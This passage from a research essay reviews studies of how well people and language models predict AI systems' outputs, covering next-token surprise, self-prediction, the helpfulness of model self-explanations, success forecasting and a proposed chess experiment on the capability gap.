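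The researchers also trained a model further to change its behaviour, and its predictions about itself shifted towards the new behaviour. This shift is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. However, the advantage held only for simple questions, not for more complex tasks.

In a 2025 study, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage when they asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next. A model's answers matched the probabilities it actually assigned no better than they matched those of a very similar model. These models had no training in self-prediction, which may explain the different result. Similarity between models may be enough to explain much of what looks like self-knowledge in models without that training.

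If Binder and colleagues are right, a predictor can be more capable than an agent and still predict it less accurately than the agent predicts itself. An experiment on the capability gap would then need two baselines, the agent predicting itself and a separately trained model about as capable as the agent. The difference in accuracy between a weaker predictor and the second baseline would better estimate how much the capability gap affects prediction.

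## People predicting AI systems

A person can't list a probability for every token that might come next, the way a language model can. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a person would have to write down about 50,000 numbers before each one. Researchers therefore have to infer a person's average surprise from something people can do, such as guessing or betting.

### Measuring a person's surprise

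Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) uses a guessing game. A subject guesses each character of an unfamiliar passage in turn, and keeps guessing until they get it right. The experimenter records only the number of guesses each character took, which is between 1 and 27 because the possible characters are the 26 letters and the space. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject's first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

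These counts narrow down the entropy of the text but don't determine it. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second guess is right the other 20 percent. Those counts are consistent with an average surprise of 0.72 bits if every character is an 80–20 choice, but only 0.4 bits if the subject is certain of 60 percent of the characters and torn evenly between two options for the rest. Shannon proved that for an ideal predictor the entropy lies between two extremes of this kind. With the previous 100 letters known, the experimental limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

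The upper limit also estimates the person's own cross-entropy, but it can be too high or too low. It ignores that people know when they are sure, which raises the estimate. But it takes the probabilities from the record of right guesses, so it never penalises a subject for overconfidence, and this lowers the estimate.

According to the information theorist Kontoyiannis, Thomas Cover and Roger King modified the game in 1978 by having subjects bet on the next character. A bet on the right character returns 27 times the stake. If a subject divides all their money among the 27 characters, the division shows the probability they assign to each one. If half the money is on the right character, the total grows 13.5 times, or 3.75 doublings. A perfect forecast would have produced log₂ 27, or 4.75, doublings. The difference of 1 bit is the surprisal of that character.

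Twelve subjects bet on 75 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, taking about five hours each. The average subject's surprise was 1.59 bits per character and the best subject's was 1.29. Pooling all twelve sets of bets gave 1.25. Unlike the guessing game, betting penalises overconfidence. Its main bias is that people bet too much on long shots, as they do in lotteries, which makes their surprise higher than it would be if they bet according to their beliefs.

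*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on ordinary web text. In the first experiment, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 56 percent right, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 percent. Some of the gap came from the odd way models split text into tokens, and it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

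The second experiment estimated surprise from comparisons between two tokens. Suppose only three words could come next, and a person thinks the second is half as likely as the first and the third a quarter as likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the first word has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. Nobody could make all the comparisons for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers drew the alternatives from the smallest version of GPT-2 and corrected for how often it produces each one. For 120 passages, 54 people judged how likely one token was to be the real one rather than the other.

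This method also has biases in both directions. With only about ten alternatives per passage, it tends to miss rare tokens that the person would have given a lot of weight, so it underestimates surprise. When Shlegeris and colleagues checked it on a small model whose true surprise they knew, the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low, even with about 40 alternatives. But players could choose only 11 probabilities, from 1 to 99 percent, and some found the scoring confusing, which would make their surprise look too high. People still did worse than GPT-2 by much more than 0.5 bits.

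People predict web text less well than a model that writes less coherently than they do. To write coherently, a person needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to know how likely the alternatives are, as a predictor does. Ordinary people wrote most of the text, so a reader's high surprise per token is not evidence that the writer is more capable than the reader.

### Which questions people trust a model with

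In most studies of people predicting AI, participants forecast a whole answer rather than a token. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to predict only whether an answer would be right. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these pairs of estimates across 79 kinds of task.

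Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. The revisions people did make were regular enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018, to learn to predict them. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could tell them apart 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. People also seem to learn more from failure, since BERT predicted a 46 percent chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

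A better model can be less useful if users assume that a model that solves hard problems can also solve easier ones. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a user correctly gives it only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve a hard problem and trusts it with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, while the second answers only two thirds correctly.

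To test for this, Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models on how well their results matched the expectations BERT predicted people would have. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) when the penalty for trusting a wrong answer equaled the penalty for rejecting a right one. When the penalty for trusting a wrong answer was 99 times as large, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored best (0.392).

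The second result is weaker than it sounds. At a weight of 99 to 1, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people would give GPT-4 about a 62 percent chance of being right on those questions, compared with about 61 percent for Alpaca. That is a tiny difference for an estimate based on 500 pairs of questions. The formula also divides by the number of errors, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer of them. Suppose GPT-4 missed 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca missed 60. People who accepted 62 percent of GPT-4's wrong answers and 61 percent of Alpaca's would accept about 12 from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The finding suggests that people are no better at spotting where a stronger model will fail, but not that the stronger model is more dangerous to use.

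### Whether explanations help

If people can't predict a model's behavior from its past answers, its explanations of its reasoning might help. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines *counterfactual simulatability* as how well an explanation of one answer lets people infer the model's answers to related questions.

For example, GPT-4 wrote that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't. The explanation was sensible, but it gave the reader a false idea of what the model would do.

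Chen and colleagues had people use explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer the models' answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The inferences were right about 77 percent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation with how often it led to the right inference (0.012, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models more predictable.

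The study had no group that predicted without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. Its accuracy figure also covers only the questions where people thought the explanation implied an answer, about 59 percent of the total. If people had tossed a coin for the rest, their accuracy across all the questions would have been closer to 69 percent.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. They gave 28 volunteers a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. The volunteers made one set of predictions without GPT-4's explanation and another with it. Language models wrote some of the follow-ups, and others made one controlled change to the original question:

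| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Reverses an assumption | 36 | 40 |
| Adds relevant facts | 76 | 82 |
| Replaces a key term | 76 | 80 |
| Changes "all" to "some", or similar | 82 | 84 |
| All | 61.4 | 63.4 |

Accuracy was 2 percentage points higher with the explanations, a difference that could be chance with 100 questions of each kind. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from considering the problem a second time, but the explanations clearly raised confidence more than accuracy. When a follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin flip, with or without the explanations.

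The volunteers' notes show that the explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up, such as which pupils get a free school lunch. Sometimes the explanations led people away from a correct first guess, because a persuasive detail had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

### When the predictors are models

Language models gain more from explanations than people do. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But these models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 percent of the time, so we can't assume people would gain as much. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Their study covered the narrower question of what an explanation implies.

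The largest study of this kind used only models as predictors. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases came from real records, and a pair might be two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, both with and without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison, which holds everything fixed except the explanation.

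The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Since a predictor that is already right 90 percent of the time has little left to gain, Mayne and colleagues also divide the improvement by the most that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 70 to 79 percent, for instance, is a normalised gain of 9/30, or 30 percent. The 18 models' normalised gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those written for the same answer by a model from another family. This fits the earlier evidence that some models can predict themselves unusually well.

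Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

The researchers also estimated how much of the shortfall from a perfect normalised gain of 100 percent came from randomness in the models' answers. For one model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have a gain of 78 percent, but the actual gain was 36 percent. So about a third of the shortfall came from the model's randomness, and the rest from what the predictors didn't know or couldn't work out. This is close to the distinction between entropy and excess surprise, which studies of explanations rarely draw.

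The benefit doesn't carry over to every task. *Would this change your answer?*, a paper from August 2026, gave five predictors a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked what would have changed that behaviour. The paper reports that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models gave the predictors no advantage. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

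In both this study and Hong and Roth's, the same explanation helped weaker predictors more, partly because stronger predictors start with higher accuracy and have less to gain. The measured difference in accuracy between strong and weak predictors may therefore depend on whether the predictors can read the acting agent's explanations.

### From yes or no to whole texts

All of these predictions are about answers with very few options. Nobody could predict the exact words of a longer text, but a reader might predict some of its content. If a model writes that its news summaries always include the key event, we can expect its summary of an article on the Paris Olympics' opening ceremony to mention the ceremony.

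Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They broke each of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations into separate points and had people check how many of them the model followed in a new case. The score was 81 to 89 percent for news summaries but only 51 to 59 percent for medical suggestions. Medical advice depends on details, so a small change in symptoms can change what the model recommends.

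Participants in that study checked finished texts instead of predicting them in advance. This is easier, but hindsight can make a text look more predictable than it was. The score also ignores everything in the text that the explanation didn't mention, so a model could follow every point in its explanation and still recommend a drug that nobody expected.

### Predicting success instead of the answer

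Predicting that a system will succeed can be much easier than predicting what it will do, as in Vingean uncertainty. In the earlier example, the agent answers 90 percent of questions correctly and the predictor's own best score is 50 percent, so the predictor can guess at most 60 percent of the agent's answers. But it can forecast whether the agent will be right with 90 percent accuracy by predicting success every time.

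The 90 percent is not evidence of insight into particular questions. A useful forecast has to identify the 10 percent that the agent will get wrong. If a question is yes-or-no, a forecaster who knows the right answer and correctly predicts a mistake also knows what the agent will say, but with four options the forecaster still has to choose among three wrong answers.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to forecast whether a model will succeed on a given question. The method rates each question's demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, on 18 scales. GPT-4o assigns each rating from 0 to 5 by following a written rubric, according to *Scales++* (2025), which reuses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of test questions. A model's results on many rated questions then show what level it can handle on each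 scale.

If a model can usually handle quantitative demands up to level 3 and a new question rates 5, the model will probably fail, even if the question is easy in every other respect. The full method involves training a separate program, called an assessor, on the ratings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports high predictive power for the assessor, including on kinds of test not included in its training data.

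The assessor's accuracy is not comparable to the 63 percent that Hong and Roth's volunteers achieved, because the volunteers predicted answers, while the assessor predicts success. The questions also differed, and the volunteers saw one answer at a time, while the assessor learns from a model's results on many questions. Vafa's participants did forecast success, but they also saw only one earlier answer, and the study scored models against a simulation of people's beliefs. A fair comparison would give people and an assessor the same questions and the same record of the model's past results, then score both with surprisal. It should also include a forecast based only on the model's overall success rate.

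### Guessing an opponent's number

People sometimes have to act on a prediction of what an AI system will do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a game in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone chose at random, the average would be about 50 and the best choice around 33. But if everyone reasons that far, the best choice drops again, and perfectly logical players who expect each other to be logical all choose 0.

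Students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well or, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Both models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) chose 50, so they were less capable than these students had expected.

Their winnings would not have revealed the mistake, because every number from 0 to 49 wins against two opponents who both choose 50. If a student chose 0, for example, the average would be 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Beating an AI opponent therefore doesn't show that a person predicted it correctly. The researchers asked the students to forecast other students' choices in one version of the game, but inferred what the students expected the models to do from how they played and the reasons they gave.

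### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies the capability gap between people and the system whose actions they predict. Chen and colleagues compared two models, but GPT-4 was both more capable and better at explaining itself, and no group predicted without explanations. Most people could also answer the yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", with a little thought, so the model had little room to outperform the person predicting it.

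The people were mostly students, volunteers and online workers, so some of their errors may come from unfamiliarity with language models rather than a gap in ability. The systems also go out of date quickly, and the newest one whose outputs people had to infer or check was GPT-4 Turbo. A company can also update a model without changing its name, so people in a study that lasts for months may be learning to predict a version that has already been replaced.

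Chess would be a good place to start. Researchers could recruit players with known ratings and show them positions from games by one engine set to several strengths. A position has only about 30 legal moves, so the players could bet on all of them, as Cover and King's subjects did. Every version of the engine would choose a move in the same positions, to keep the comparison fair. The researchers could run each version many times to measure its own randomness, then subtract that from the players' surprise to get excess surprise. At four minutes per bet, though, a 40-move game would take each player 2 hours and 40 minutes.

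Longer plans would need another method, because nobody can list every way an AI agent might carry out a week's work. Chen and colleagues suggest mixing a model's real output with fakes and asking people to pick the real one. The same test could use plans from agents of different ability carrying out the same task. The result would depend heavily on the fakes, because if they are obviously foolish, people will easily pick out the real plan even if nobody could have predicted it.
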